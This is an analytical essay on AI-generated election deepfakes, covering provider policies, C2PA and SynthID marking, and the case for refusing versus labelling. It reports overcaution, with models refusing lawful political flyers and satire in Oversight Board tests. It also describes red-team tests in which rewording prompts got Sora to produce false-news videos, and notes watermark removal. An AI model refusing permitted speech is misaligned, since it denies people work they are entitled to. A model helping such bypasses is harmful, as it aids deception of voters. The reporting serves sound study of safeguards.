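OpenAI closed Sora's website and app on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) had reported in March that OpenAI would close Sora and would not support video generation in ChatGPT, and described the decision as part of a turn from costly consumer products towards business. A campaign worker who wants the confession video today would have to go to another company.

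Google also uses SynthID and C2PA. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) announced in July that the company would sign the European code on marking AI content. She named OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and the voice company ElevenLabs among the firms working with Google on shared watermarking tools. ElevenLabs' involvement matters for the cloned-voice request because an audio clip can't display a written notice. Massin also complained that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse the people they are meant to help.

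Gemini traced Greg Abbott's image of Talarico to Google's tools. Such tracing happens only after someone has posted an image, so it did not stop Abbott from posting his without a label.

Midjourney, an image generator, has the simplest rule, which bars users from making images for political campaigns or to influence elections. Unlike OpenAI's ban, this rule doesn't depend on scale, so on its face it covers the volunteer's poster. It also covers the crowd image and the cartoon if Midjourney finds out what they are for.

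Adobe has put more emphasis on provenance. It launched its Firefly image generator in 2023 with C2PA records attached to the output. A file that a campaign designer makes with such a tool carries a record of its origin until someone exports it through software that drops the metadata.

Developers have less control over how people use open-weight models. Black Forest Labs, a German company, has published the weights of some of its FLUX image models, which are the files needed to run them on one's own computer. A licence can prohibit deceptive uses, but compliance depends in practice on the user, because the developer can't see or refuse prompts given to downloaded copies. A user with some technical skill can also remove a filter or a watermarking step from the surrounding software.

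| Measure | Company and scope | Date of rule or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on campaign material | OpenAI, for messaging at scale | Policies effective 20 November 2026 |
| Ban on campaign material | Midjourney, for any campaign image | Standing rule |
| Limit on real people's likenesses | OpenAI, where there is no consent and authenticity could be confused | Policies effective 20 November 2026 |
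| Cartoon in place of a realistic image | OpenAI, for scenes of election interference or that may discourage voting | Announced 20 October 2026 |
| Visible label | OpenAI's Sora, on its videos | 2025; app closed 26 April 2026 |
| Machine-readable mark | OpenAI (images) and Google, both with C2PA and SynthID | 2026 |
| Duty to declare AI content | Google and Meta, for political advertisers | Introduced November 2023 and January 2024 |

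### What Google and Meta ask of advertisers

The last row of the table covers Google and Meta as platforms. Google began requiring election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content in November 2023, and Meta introduced a similar rule for political and social-issue ads in January 2024. Both rules covered realistic depictions of things people never said or did and of events that never happened, but exempted trivial edits such as cropping and colour correction. Advertisers make the declaration when they submit the ad, and this produces the small grey "digitally created" line that the New York University researchers had to search for by hand.

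These rules are closer to the state disclosure laws than to anything in OpenAI's policies. They allow the ad to run and require only that viewers be told. They apply whichever company's model made the item, so they can cover a video from an open-weight model that no one else could have refused to make. But they depend on the sponsor's honesty. Google could in principle check submitted ads for its SynthID watermark, but that would catch only ads made with tools that use SynthID, and only if the watermark had survived editing.

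OpenAI avoids the question as a platform because it doesn't accept political advertising on ChatGPT at all.

### When the request goes through a text assistant

Many people get images by asking a chatbot, which passes a prompt to an image tool. The same chatbot can also write the script for a fake confession before anyone films or generates it. Two companies have published long documents on how their text models should behave, and both documents are relevant to how a chatbot handles these requests.

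OpenAI's Model Spec is its formal framework for model behaviour, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says the February 2025 edition required the assistant to comply with applicable laws, which included not producing illegal content, and barred it from facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". The autumn 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), added a commitment by the company itself not to allow anyone to use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

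The rule about laws would rarely decide our cases, because most state laws apply to publishing an unlabelled deepfake, not to making one. A model that refuses only illegal content could therefore make the confession video in Oregon and leave the sponsor to add the label. Maryland, whose law covers creation, is a partial exception. The rule on political manipulation may not cover an ad for the general public, which isn't obviously "targeted", however false it is.

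OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new edition reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so they give a model little help with hard cases. A request for a realistic but absurd video like Blakeman's park scene would be a hard case.

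Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model, Claude, and directly shapes the model's training. When Anthropic announced the current version, it argued that models need to understand the reasons behind what they are asked to do, because rigid rules can produce bad results in unforeseen situations. It kept a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints.

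*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* lists these constraints, which include bans on helping to build weapons of mass destruction, attacking critical infrastructure and helping a group to seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Political deepfakes aren't on the list. The essay also quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair and trustworthy.

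Claude therefore has to judge a request for a fake confession script on its merits. It can treat a script for an attack ad differently from one for a media-literacy class, which a flat ban wouldn't allow, but its answer is harder to predict. Claude should also be even-handed, so if it helps one party's campaign with a mocking cartoon, it should help the other's. That principle doesn't determine whether Claude should help both or neither.

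### Fifteen public figures at a protest

Written rules are only useful if the systems follow them. In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at the scene of a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports results for five of them:

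| System | Result in the October 2025 test |
|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | Allowed all fifteen figures |
| Meta AI | Declined only Taylor Swift |
| Gemini (Google) | Allowed realistic images of figures including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Andrew Cuomo |
| ChatGPT's 4o image generator (OpenAI) | Allowed about half |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Made no video of a person without a tagged "cameo", a likeness that its owner had opted to share |

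Grok and Meta AI also produced depictions of Zohran Mamdani that didn't look like him. The poor likeness is a kind of accidental safeguard for viewers who know his face. It would protect little-known local candidates best if their faces are rarer in training data, but only until a user uploads a photograph of them.

The two OpenAI systems gave opposite results in the same month. The company explained to CJR that hyperrealistic video and audio raise particular concerns about likeness and deception. Public figures who didn't want ChatGPT to depict them had to opt out by filling in a form. The people ChatGPT placed at the protest included JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York, who were then campaigning.

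This was a big change from the 2024 presidential election, when OpenAI said publicly that DALL·E, its image generator at the time, would decline to depict real people, including candidates. Google had a similar restriction, and until October 2025 Gemini was among the strictest systems in the Tow Center's tests. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's former head of model behaviour, defended the looser approach by arguing that employees of AI companies shouldn't be "the arbiters" of what people may create.

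The picture of Vance at a protest that ChatGPT made in this test would seem to conflict with OpenAI's current ban on likenesses that could confuse authenticity, unless Vance consented. But OpenAI revised its usage policies on 29 October 2025, nearly three weeks after CJR published, and has since replaced the image model. The result is therefore better evidence of how quickly a provider's rules can change than of how ChatGPT would respond now.

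The test scene was also fairly mild. Politicians do go to protests, and a picture of one there needn't be damaging. A system that allows it might still refuse to depict a bribe. The test does show that a sponsor could get a realistic image of a named politician in an invented situation from most of the big chatbots, and that no consistent industry rule prevented this. The result is awkward for Meta because its generator readily made the sort of picture that its advertising rules would require a political advertiser to declare before running it on Facebook.

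### False news from Sora 2

Sora's tight rules on likenesses did not extend to events. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes how the news-rating company NewsGuard tested whether the second version of the tool would illustrate false claims. On 14 October 2025, two analysts took 20 recent false claims from NewsGuard's database and typed each one in as a plain statement. One prompt described a German official signing a secret deal to accept 500,000 migrants a year from Britain. Another described pro-Russian Ukrainians derailing a train full of Western aid.

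Sora made a video for 11 of the 20 claims at the first attempt. When it refused, the analysts tried up to two new phrasings, such as asking for a news report about the claim or changing "ICE agent" to "immigration official". Rewording produced videos for five of the nine claims Sora had initially refused, bringing the total to 16, or 80%. That is the success rate for a moderately persistent user, while a casual user's would have been closer to 55%.

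Three of the 16 successful videos depicted false claims of election fraud in Moldova, including one of an official destroying ballots. The claims originated with Russian influence operations. Most of the 16 videos were styled as news broadcasts, with an invented anchor reading the false claim. Sora refused four other claims, including one about the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters, and the analysts could find no clear reason why it refused these and not the others.

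The analysts left out six claims about named public officials because OpenAI said that Sora would not depict public figures. The test therefore doesn't bear directly on the confession video, but it is much more relevant to the cheering crowd. Sora's filters protected identifiable people but mostly allowed invented events with anonymous people. Oregon's law has the same gap, as the rioters in Jonathan Lockwood's video showed. A sponsor who avoids depicting identifiable people may therefore escape both the provider's filter and the state's definition.

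OpenAI's written policy prohibited more than its filter blocked. A spokesperson told NewsGuard that the company prohibited misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and Rubinson and Chomnalez thought their videos appeared to violate that rule. A fake broadcast about ballot-stuffing is misleading if someone posts it as news. But to enforce the rule, a filter that checks only the prompt would have to determine that the claim is false and that the user won't present the clip as fiction.

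Sora's protection for named people was better but not perfect. It blocked prompts that mentioned the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October it produced a man resembling him when the analysts asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same approach failed on 15 and 16 October, and similar descriptions of Trump and Elon Musk also failed. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw within days, or the first result may have been luck.

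A free online tool removed Sora's visible watermark in about four minutes, leaving some blurring where it had been. NewsGuard also found three Sora videos, supposedly of police detaining and pepper-spraying antifa protesters, that drew millions of views with the watermark still on them. Many users seemed to think the videos were real.

Other accounts of Sora's first weeks differ on how strict it was about real people. CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2’s deepfake risks* (2025) says the tool launched without guardrails against impersonating politicians and celebrities, and that OpenAI tightened its policy in October after complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and his union. The Tow Center found Sora restrictive by 9 October but noted that the restrictions had tightened in the preceding days. The detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes with Sora within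 a day of its release.

According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI also restricted users from uploading photographs of realistic people and barred video uploads at launch, which would have made it hard to animate a picture of a local candidate. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* reported that users who shared their own likeness could later forbid others to put it in political videos. This feature was unusual because it let the depicted person decide, while most rules leave that decision to the provider.

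The October policy still covered only living people. Users could make John F. Kennedy or Martin Luther King Jr. say anything, and some made racist videos of King, which OpenAI took down after his relatives complained. Under the same policy, a campaign could have made a video of a dead president endorsing its candidate. In November the advocacy group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to take Sora offline until it had better safeguards. OpenAI replied by pointing to its consent rules, watermarks and metadata. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI had already acknowledged in its system card that some deceptive content is "highly contextual" and hard for classifiers to detect.

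### OpenAI's own results in 2026

Nobody can repeat these tests on Sora because it has closed. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives more recent numbers for OpenAI's current line of image generators, though they are the company's own. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a later version, Images 2.6.

Version 2.5 checks a request at three points. First, a language model refuses requests that break the rules. Next, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and policy, examines the prompt and any uploaded picture. The same model then inspects the finished image before the user sees it. This last check could catch a prompt such as "Ukraine's wartime chief", because the face in the image could identify a person the prompt doesn't name.

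OpenAI tested the system with prompts it had written to provoke violations. In the political category, the main model, Sunburst, produced an acceptable image for 90.4% of prompts. The safeguards blocked an unacceptable image for 9.2%, and an unacceptable image got through for 0.35%. Unacceptable images got through for 0.71% of prompts with the lighter model, Flare, and 1.06% with the older Images 2.0. These percentages fit a set of 282 prompts in which the three models failed once, twice and three times, respectively. With so few failures, the apparent improvement could easily be chance, and OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference between the models on this measure.

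Failures were more common in a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, religious satire, and attempts to trick the filters. Sunburst let through 1.64% in that category. A picture of the rival taking a bribe might belong in either category.

OpenAI's failure rate of below 1% isn't directly comparable to Sora's 80% because the two figures measure different things. NewsGuard counted any video that advanced a false claim, while OpenAI counted still images that automated graders judged to violate OpenAI's own policy. An image of an anonymous official shredding ballots might count as a failure by NewsGuard's standard but be acceptable by OpenAI's, particularly now that ChatGPT would draw it as a cartoon.

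The card also doesn't show how often the system refuses harmless requests, such as the burglar cartoon, because all of its test prompts were meant to cause trouble. Those refusals are the mistakes that would matter most to an honest campaign or a satirist. A check on a single image also can't enforce the ban on campaigning at scale, because the same picture of a smiling candidate in front of a crowd could be used in a private planning memo, which OpenAI allows, or in ten thousand personalised ads, which it doesn't.

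## The case for refusing

In November 2025, Public Citizen argued for refusal on the largest scale, calling for Sora to be taken offline in its letter *Urgent Demand to Remove the Sora 2 AI Video Tool*. The group conceded that people made fun videos with Sora but argued that the damage to trust in visual evidence was far greater. It also warned that before the 2026 midterms the tool could spread propaganda whose emotional effect would make debunking "irrelevant".

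OpenAI delayed the first version of Sora until after the 2024 elections because it feared realistic disinformation, according to CyberScoop. A model could refuse a single request, such as the one for the confession video, for the same reason.

### Why a label might not be enough

The argument starts from the claim that some fakes mislead even people who know they are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using a clip very similar to our example. The clip appears to be secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he took a bribe. The researchers had swapped another man's face onto the actor's. One group first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out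 the confession.

Fifty-three percent of the warned viewers judged Carter guilty because of what they saw in the video, compared with 12 percent of the control group. Some warned viewers may have distrusted the warning, but of the 52 who agreed that the video was a deepfake, 28 still relied on it to find him guilty.

A second experiment added a group who saw the deepfake with no warning, and 86.5% of them found Carter guilty based on the video, compared with 47.1% of those who were warned and 10.4% of the control group. The warning therefore removed about half of the video's effect, but a provider that made the confession video with an equally clear label might still leave almost half of its viewers believing the bribe had happened.

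The experiment has limits. The groups in those last comparisons had only 34 to 48 people each. Carter was invented, so participants had no other information about the character, whereas voters usually know something about a real candidate. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that their framing of the task may explain some of the result. A viewer might treat the clip as part of a story and judge the character by it, as people do with films. But the warning was blunter than the process label that California prescribes, so a legal label might be less effective.

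Real politicians seem to be affected too. PsyPost reports an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations, even though viewers found the videos far less believable than genuine articles. Forgetting that a video was fake is probably not the main problem. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* summarises a study of labelled Joe Biden videos in which participants correctly recalled 93.8% of the time that a statement came from a deepfake. People can remember that a confession was fake and still think worse of the person who appeared to make it.

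The next premise is that the provider loses control of the file once the user downloads it. NewsGuard needed about four minutes to remove Sora's visible watermark, so a provider that adds a label can't promise that voters will see it.

Corrections may also come too late, because a fake that appears on the last weekend of a campaign can reach voters before a fact-check does. Official remedies are even slower, as the unresolved complaint about Bruce Blakeman's ads shows. A few states also ban some deepfakes even when they are labeled, so a provider that relied on labels there could give a campaign a file that the campaign could not legally use.

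Supporters of refusal add that the user loses little. A campaign that believes its rival is corrupt can still say so in a speech, a written ad or a cartoon, just without the false evidence.

### Three versions of refusal

These premises apply well to the confession video but barely to the burglar cartoon. How much a provider should refuse therefore depends on which of three policies it is considering. A campaign ban covers all campaign material, a likeness ban covers realistic depictions of real candidates, and a conditional refusal applies only when the user declines to disclose.

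| Request | Campaign ban | Likeness ban | Conditional refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's fake confession | Refuse | Refuse | Make it if the user agrees to disclose |
| Own candidate's voice in Spanish | Refuse | Refuse, unless there is an exception for consent | Make it if the user agrees to disclose |
| Realistic cheering crowd | Refuse | Make it | Make it if the user agrees to disclose |
| Burglar cartoon | Refuse | Make it | Make it, where no disclosure is due |

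Midjourney bans images made for political campaigns. This rule is appealing because it can be applied without deciding whether an event happened, whether a joke is satire or which state's law applies. But applying it requires knowing what the picture is for, and a user can avoid the ban by not mentioning the campaign. The ban also blocks many images that would mislead nobody, so it needs further justification, such as OpenAI's view that society needs time to adapt.

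The evidence about labels supports a likeness ban more directly. The ban's main gap is that it doesn't cover false scenes with no real candidate in them. According to CyberScoop, AI videos during the 2025 federal shutdown showed invented food-stamp recipients raging about their benefits, and Fox News at first reported them as genuine. Some of the clips briefly showed a Sora watermark. A likeness ban would have allowed all of these videos, just as it would allow the cheering crowd.

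Conditional refusal, by contrast, assumes that disclosure is good enough. Its obvious weakness is that a user who plans to deceive voters can promise to disclose and then not do it. The promise might still be useful afterwards, because many state laws depend on what the distributor knew, and a sponsor who had agreed in writing to label a clip would struggle to plead ignorance.

### How a provider builds a refusal

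Developers first train the model itself to decline. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, describes how this works for text models. During reinforcement learning, developers give unwanted answers low scores, which makes the model less likely to produce them. Companies then add separate filters around the model.

For the confession video, these filters could check the prompt, any uploads and the finished clip, much as OpenAI's do for images in ChatGPT. Checking the prompt first can stop the job before the provider spends money generating video. But a prompt that says only "make this man confess" seems harmless until the system examines the attached photograph. Software can compare an uploaded face or voice with those of known public figures, or the provider can require proof that the person has agreed.

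The check on faces and voices matters most for obscure candidates. A provider's list of protected politicians will include presidents and senators, but it will probably miss a candidate for county commission. Sora's opt-in rule avoided this problem by blocking the use of a person's likeness unless that person had given permission. OpenAI backed the rule with a video-and-audio check, and people could withdraw their permission later. Such a rule protects the county candidate as well as the president, and it would let a campaign clone its own candidate's voice.

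A conditional refusal needs one more step, in which the user states whether the item will carry a disclosure and the system stores the answer. No filter can check that answer at the time, because the item has not been published yet.

### Law-following AI

Another argument for refusal is based on respect for the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. The paper uses "agents" to mean systems that carry out tasks on a computer, such as sending messages or making purchases.

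O'Keefe and colleagues compare AI agents to human employees, who must obey the law even when their boss orders them to break it. They call an agent without this duty an "AI henchman", which would break the law whenever doing so helped its user and seemed likely to succeed. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by AI henchmen would lose this important protection against tyranny. They also think that laws are a more legitimate guide for AI than a company's own values, because democratic institutions made those laws. They add that today's models can read and reason about statutes in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate each law into computer code.

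For the confession video in Oregon, this principle has the same limit as the Model Spec's rule on illegal content. The campaign breaks the law only when it publishes the clip without a label, so the request to make the clip is not itself illegal.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that media generators can produce illegal content, but they focus on agents, which can do many more kinds of harm. They are unsure which laws an agent should have to follow, but they prioritize foundational ones, such as the core of criminal law, and might let agents take some legal risk. They consider their case strongest for agents that exercise government power, which is very different from generating campaign ads subject to a state disclaimer rule.

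The case for refusing is stronger if a campaign worker writes that the clip will run in October without a label. The model would then be knowingly helping with a planned violation, and a human video editor who did the same might share legal responsibility in some states. This is a good argument for conditional refusal, at least when the user discloses the plan. The case is also stronger if the worker asks an agent to make the clip and post it on the campaign's page. The agent would then be publishing the clip itself, and a law-following agent would have to add the label or decline to post.

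Even then, the agent would need to interpret the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cautions that human concepts such as intent don't transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. Maryland's ban, which covers creation, depends on that kind of concept. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having the agent predict how a court would rule in doubtful cases. To do this correctly in Montana in August 2026, an agent would have had to predict that a federal judge would find the state's deepfake law unconstitutional the following month.

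*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) raises a further difficulty. A system that follows only the letter of a law may defeat its purpose, while one that follows the spirit must make the value judgements that the law was supposed to replace. The purpose of a disclosure law is fairly clear, though, because legislators wanted voters to know that AI made the item and allowed labelled items to run. A model that followed the spirit of Oregon's law would make the confession video and label it. So in most states, law-following gives a provider more reason to label than to refuse.

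### Satire and other lawful speech

Free-expression groups worry that refusals will spread to lawful, valuable speech. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, warns that vague legal duties could push companies to preemptively remove deepfakes that criticise politicians, even when the deepfakes are legally protected. The Future of Free Speech accepts that companies need some safeguards but objects that their rules on disinformation and hate are mostly too vague for users to know what is allowed.

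There is good evidence that text models overblock. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places that don't punish such criticism and 34% of requests about places that do, even though the testers were in Australia. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned laws against insulting the monarchy. These results are also awkward for the argument that models should follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that their argument depends on democratic legitimacy, which many such laws lack, but a developer would then have to decide which countries' laws deserve obedience.

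Claude Opus 4 refused to produce a flyer criticising the Chinese government, partly because the flyer could "be used in ways I cannot predict or control". The Board warns that such explanations don't reliably reveal why a model refused, but the stated reason matches the premise about losing control after download. On its own, that premise would justify refusing almost any leaflet. It is a good reason to refuse only when the item itself is likely to do harm.

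The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, borrows a useful test from international human rights law, which it concedes doesn't formally bind companies. A company that restricts speech should consider measures that don't interfere with speech, choose the least intrusive measure that works, and show that it achieves its aim. A provider that refuses the burglar cartoon fails this test because there is no deception to prevent. A provider that refuses the confession video can cite Clark and Lewandowsky's results as evidence that a label, the less intrusive measure, leaves much of the harm in place.

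A likeness ban would still block some real satire. Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris relied on an AI version of her voice, and a cartoon with a different voice would have been a weaker joke. Supporters of the ban can answer that Kohls could have hired an impressionist, though he would still have lost something by doing so.

Refusals have become less common but haven't disappeared. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* quotes the think tank's 2024 finding that most chatbots refused more than 40% of its controversial prompts. In the 2025 edition of the study, seven of the eight models answered at least 73%. Most were still more willing to argue for a position in the abstract than to write a social media post supporting it, and posts are much closer to what campaigns want.

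### Unequal treatment

Famous people with organised supporters tend to get protection first. AP (2026) notes that OpenAI cracked down on Sora videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers only after protests from family estates and an actors' union. When OpenAI paused the use of King's likeness, it left other famous historical figures available, according to UNC School of Law's *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). A school board candidate has no estate and probably no lawyer to press for the same protection. Requiring consent by default would address this inequality better than a longer list of protected names.

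Unequal effects on the parties are harder to avoid while one party runs most of the AI ads, as Republicans did this cycle. A provider can still test whether its model treats the same request alike when the names change. The Oversight Board found that some models refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, citing a policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump. GPT-5.2, however, refused 23% of requests about permissive places and 24% about restrictive ones, which suggests a model can refuse fairly often without favouring either group.

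Refusal can also favour rich campaigns over poor ones. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), writing for The Future of Free Speech, value generative AI partly because it lowers the barriers to taking part in public debate. A ban on campaign use removes that advantage. A well-funded candidate can still hire a film crew and a Spanish-speaking voice actor, but a poorer challenger may not be able to afford either.

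A likeness ban with an exception for consent does much less damage. The challenger can still generate stock footage, draw cartoons and translate her own speeches, but she can't fabricate footage of her opponent. She may benefit overall, because a candidate with little money would struggle to answer a fake of herself in the last week of a race.

### Users who go elsewhere

A user who is refused can try a more permissive image generator, such as Grok, or an open-weight model. Text models also vary widely, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems. These results show that permissive tools exist, but not how many refused users switch to them.

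The Sora app shut down in April 2026, yet the Wesleyan count of AI ads rose more than sixfold between late May and mid-October. Losing a popular video generator evidently didn't stop campaigns from making AI ads. It's hard to conclude much more than that, because developers kept access to Sora until September, campaigns always advertise more as an election approaches, and the researchers were getting better at finding AI ads.

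Supporters of refusal reply that it can be useful without stopping everyone. Sora kept refusing some requests even after NewsGuard's analysts reworded their prompts, and many casual users would not have tried rewording. However, a campaign with a media budget can pay a consultant to find a tool that works. Refusal therefore probably deters fans and impulsive posters more than it deters the professional sponsors whom most disclosure laws target.

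Refusing may also make some fakes harder to trace. If Google refuses to make the confession video and the campaign uses an open-weight model instead, the clip may carry neither SynthID nor provenance metadata. A provider that refuses keeps its own system out of the deception, but if the user makes the clip elsewhere, voters and platforms may have less information about it than if the provider had made and marked it.

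## The case for labels added by the provider

A user whose request is refused can often find another tool, so supporters of labelling conclude that the provider should make the requested media and mark it as AI-generated.

Supporters of provider labels argue mainly that the provider knows for certain that the item is synthetic, because its own system generated the file, and can add the mark without asking what the file is for. A system that marks every file never has to separate satire from deception, and it treats Republicans and Democrats alike.

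Marking by default also burdens honest users very little, since a campaign that intends to disclose its use of AI loses nothing if the file already contains a record of it. The default also marks files made by people who forget to disclose or don't know that they should.

### Three ways to label

In the least intrusive design, the provider puts an invisible mark in every file, using provenance metadata, a watermark or both. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires roughly this, and since 2 December it has applied to older systems as well.

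A visible label on everything a model generates reaches viewers without any help from a platform, as Sora's moving watermark did. But such labels are a nuisance to the many users who aren't deceiving anyone. A baker who generates a picture for a menu and the artist behind the burglar cartoon would get the same notice as a campaign that fabricates a confession. A notice in the corner also makes a generated clip of a handshake much less useful as stock footage.

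Putting a visible label only on political items would spare users with other purposes, such as a baker. However, the provider would then have to recognise political items, and the main attraction of labelling is that it avoids this task. Political items can be hard to recognise because someone who requests a cheering crowd in a school gym for a campaign need not mention an election.

An invisible mark is therefore the easiest design to defend, perhaps with a visible label that the user can switch on, as California's SB 942 requires. But the mark depends on other companies to read it and show viewers the result.

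### How provenance metadata works

When a model generates the cheering crowd, the provider's software, under the C2PA standard, first writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it. One statement gives the type of source, for example a generative model. OpenAI and Google both take their terms for source types from a vocabulary kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, according to IPTC (2026).

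The software then runs the picture through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel would produce a different string. The software adds the string to the manifest and signs the manifest with a key that only the provider holds. It then attaches the signed manifest to the picture, along with a certificate that identifies the provider.

To verify the record, a platform's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then uses the certificate to check the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. If these checks pass, the provider made the statements in the manifest, and nobody has changed the picture since. An editor whose software supports the standard can add another signed manifest that refers to the original, so the file keeps a history.

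The signature proves who made the statements, but not that they are true. Still, the same method can help authenticate real photographs. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) describes how Pixel phones attach signed records to photographs as they take them. A campaign that drew a large crowd could use such a record to answer claims that its photograph was fake.

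### How SynthID hides and finds a watermark

Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the image itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks. An encoder very slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and a decoder later scores how likely an image is to contain the watermark. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image model.

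Google trains the two networks together to solve this problem:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is an image, *f* is the encoder and *g* is the decoder. The symbol τ stands for a random everyday change, such as compression or resizing, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The left-hand term penalises the decoder for missing a mark after such a change, and the other for finding a mark that isn't there. The final condition limits how different the marked image may look from the original.

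After training, engineers choose the score at which the decoder reports a mark. A lower threshold catches more marked images but produces more false alarms. In comparisons with rival systems, Gowal and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%. At that rate, a platform that checked a million real photographs would wrongly flag about a thousand, so its operators would want a stricter setting.

The watermark can also carry a payload, a short hidden code that could identify the model or company behind the image. In Google's own tests, a version of SynthID for outside partners recovered 99.6% of the code's bits on average after everyday changes to the image and 89.5% after the harshest combinations of those changes, compared with 50% for guessing.

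A watermark is harder to hide if it is sturdier or carries a longer code. Google's team tested whether people could see its watermark by comparing marked and unmarked copies side by side and trying to pick the marked one. They wanted the pickers to do little better than chance. Sparse drawings and images with few colours were among the hardest to mark well. The burglar cartoon might therefore carry a weaker mark than the confession video, which would suit voters because they are more likely to mistake the video for a real event.

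Metadata and watermarks can both be lost by accident or removed on purpose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for using both, since metadata holds more detail and a watermark lasts longer. The EU's Code of Practice also requires its signatories to use both on images, audio and video.

A voter can use OpenAI's public checking tool to confirm that OpenAI's systems made an image, but OpenAI warns that the tool cannot confirm that the image is accurate or appears in the right context. If the tool finds nothing, the image could still have come from OpenAI or from another company's model.

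### Adoption by other companies

By May 2026, Google had put its SynthID watermark into more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. OpenAI began using SynthID that month for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service. It extended the watermark to supported audio on 31 July and expanded its provenance work to text in the EU in October.

The voice company ElevenLabs adopted SynthID a little later. According to its page *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, audio it produced before June 2026 has no SynthID mark. The company first marked free users' text-to-speech and a few paid features, and planned to cover every subscription and product, including dubbing, during July. ElevenLabs has since reworded the page to mention only "watermarking" and not SynthID, although Google still listed the company as a partner in late July.

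Companies that share a marking technology may not yet share a detector. ElevenLabs' guidance on checking whether its system generated a piece of audio directs people to the company's own detector, because Google's checking tools could not yet read ElevenLabs' marks. A reporter with a suspicious recording of a candidate would have to guess which company's system generated it or try one detector after another.

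### Why a mark doesn't satisfy a disclosure law

A hidden signal, however durable, can't satisfy a law that requires a notice viewers can see or hear.

A visible label from the provider might not satisfy the law either. Suppose a model puts "AI-generated" in the corner of the confession video. That notice doesn't use the sentence California's AB 2355 prescribes or New York's wording about manipulation, and it leaves out the statement Vermont requires, that the speech or conduct did not occur.

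Better design wouldn't solve this problem. The EU has published icons that read "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED", and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that versions with explicit text were clearer and easier to notice in tests in several member states. A provider could sensibly adopt those icons everywhere, but an American sponsor would still have to add the wording its state requires, so the ad would carry two labels.

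Sponsors may also mistake the provider's label for compliance. When Google introduced a setting for AI labels across five of its advertising products in July 2026, it warned in the documentation that using the setting does not guarantee that an ad is legal. A campaign volunteer who sees a label already on the clip may not read such a warning.

A provider could close much of the gap by asking where the ad will run and adding the wording that state requires. This would help an honest campaign a good deal. But the provider would need to keep track of the laws in more than 30 states, and the label would be correct only if the user answered truthfully. The provider would also have to know what legislators mean by their terms. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, found that 43 bills and laws, mostly American, defined AI and related terms inconsistently.

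### What viewers see after an upload

An invisible mark helps an ordinary viewer only if a platform reads it and shows a label. Many platforms have promised to do this. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, lists nine platforms that say they look for such marks, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

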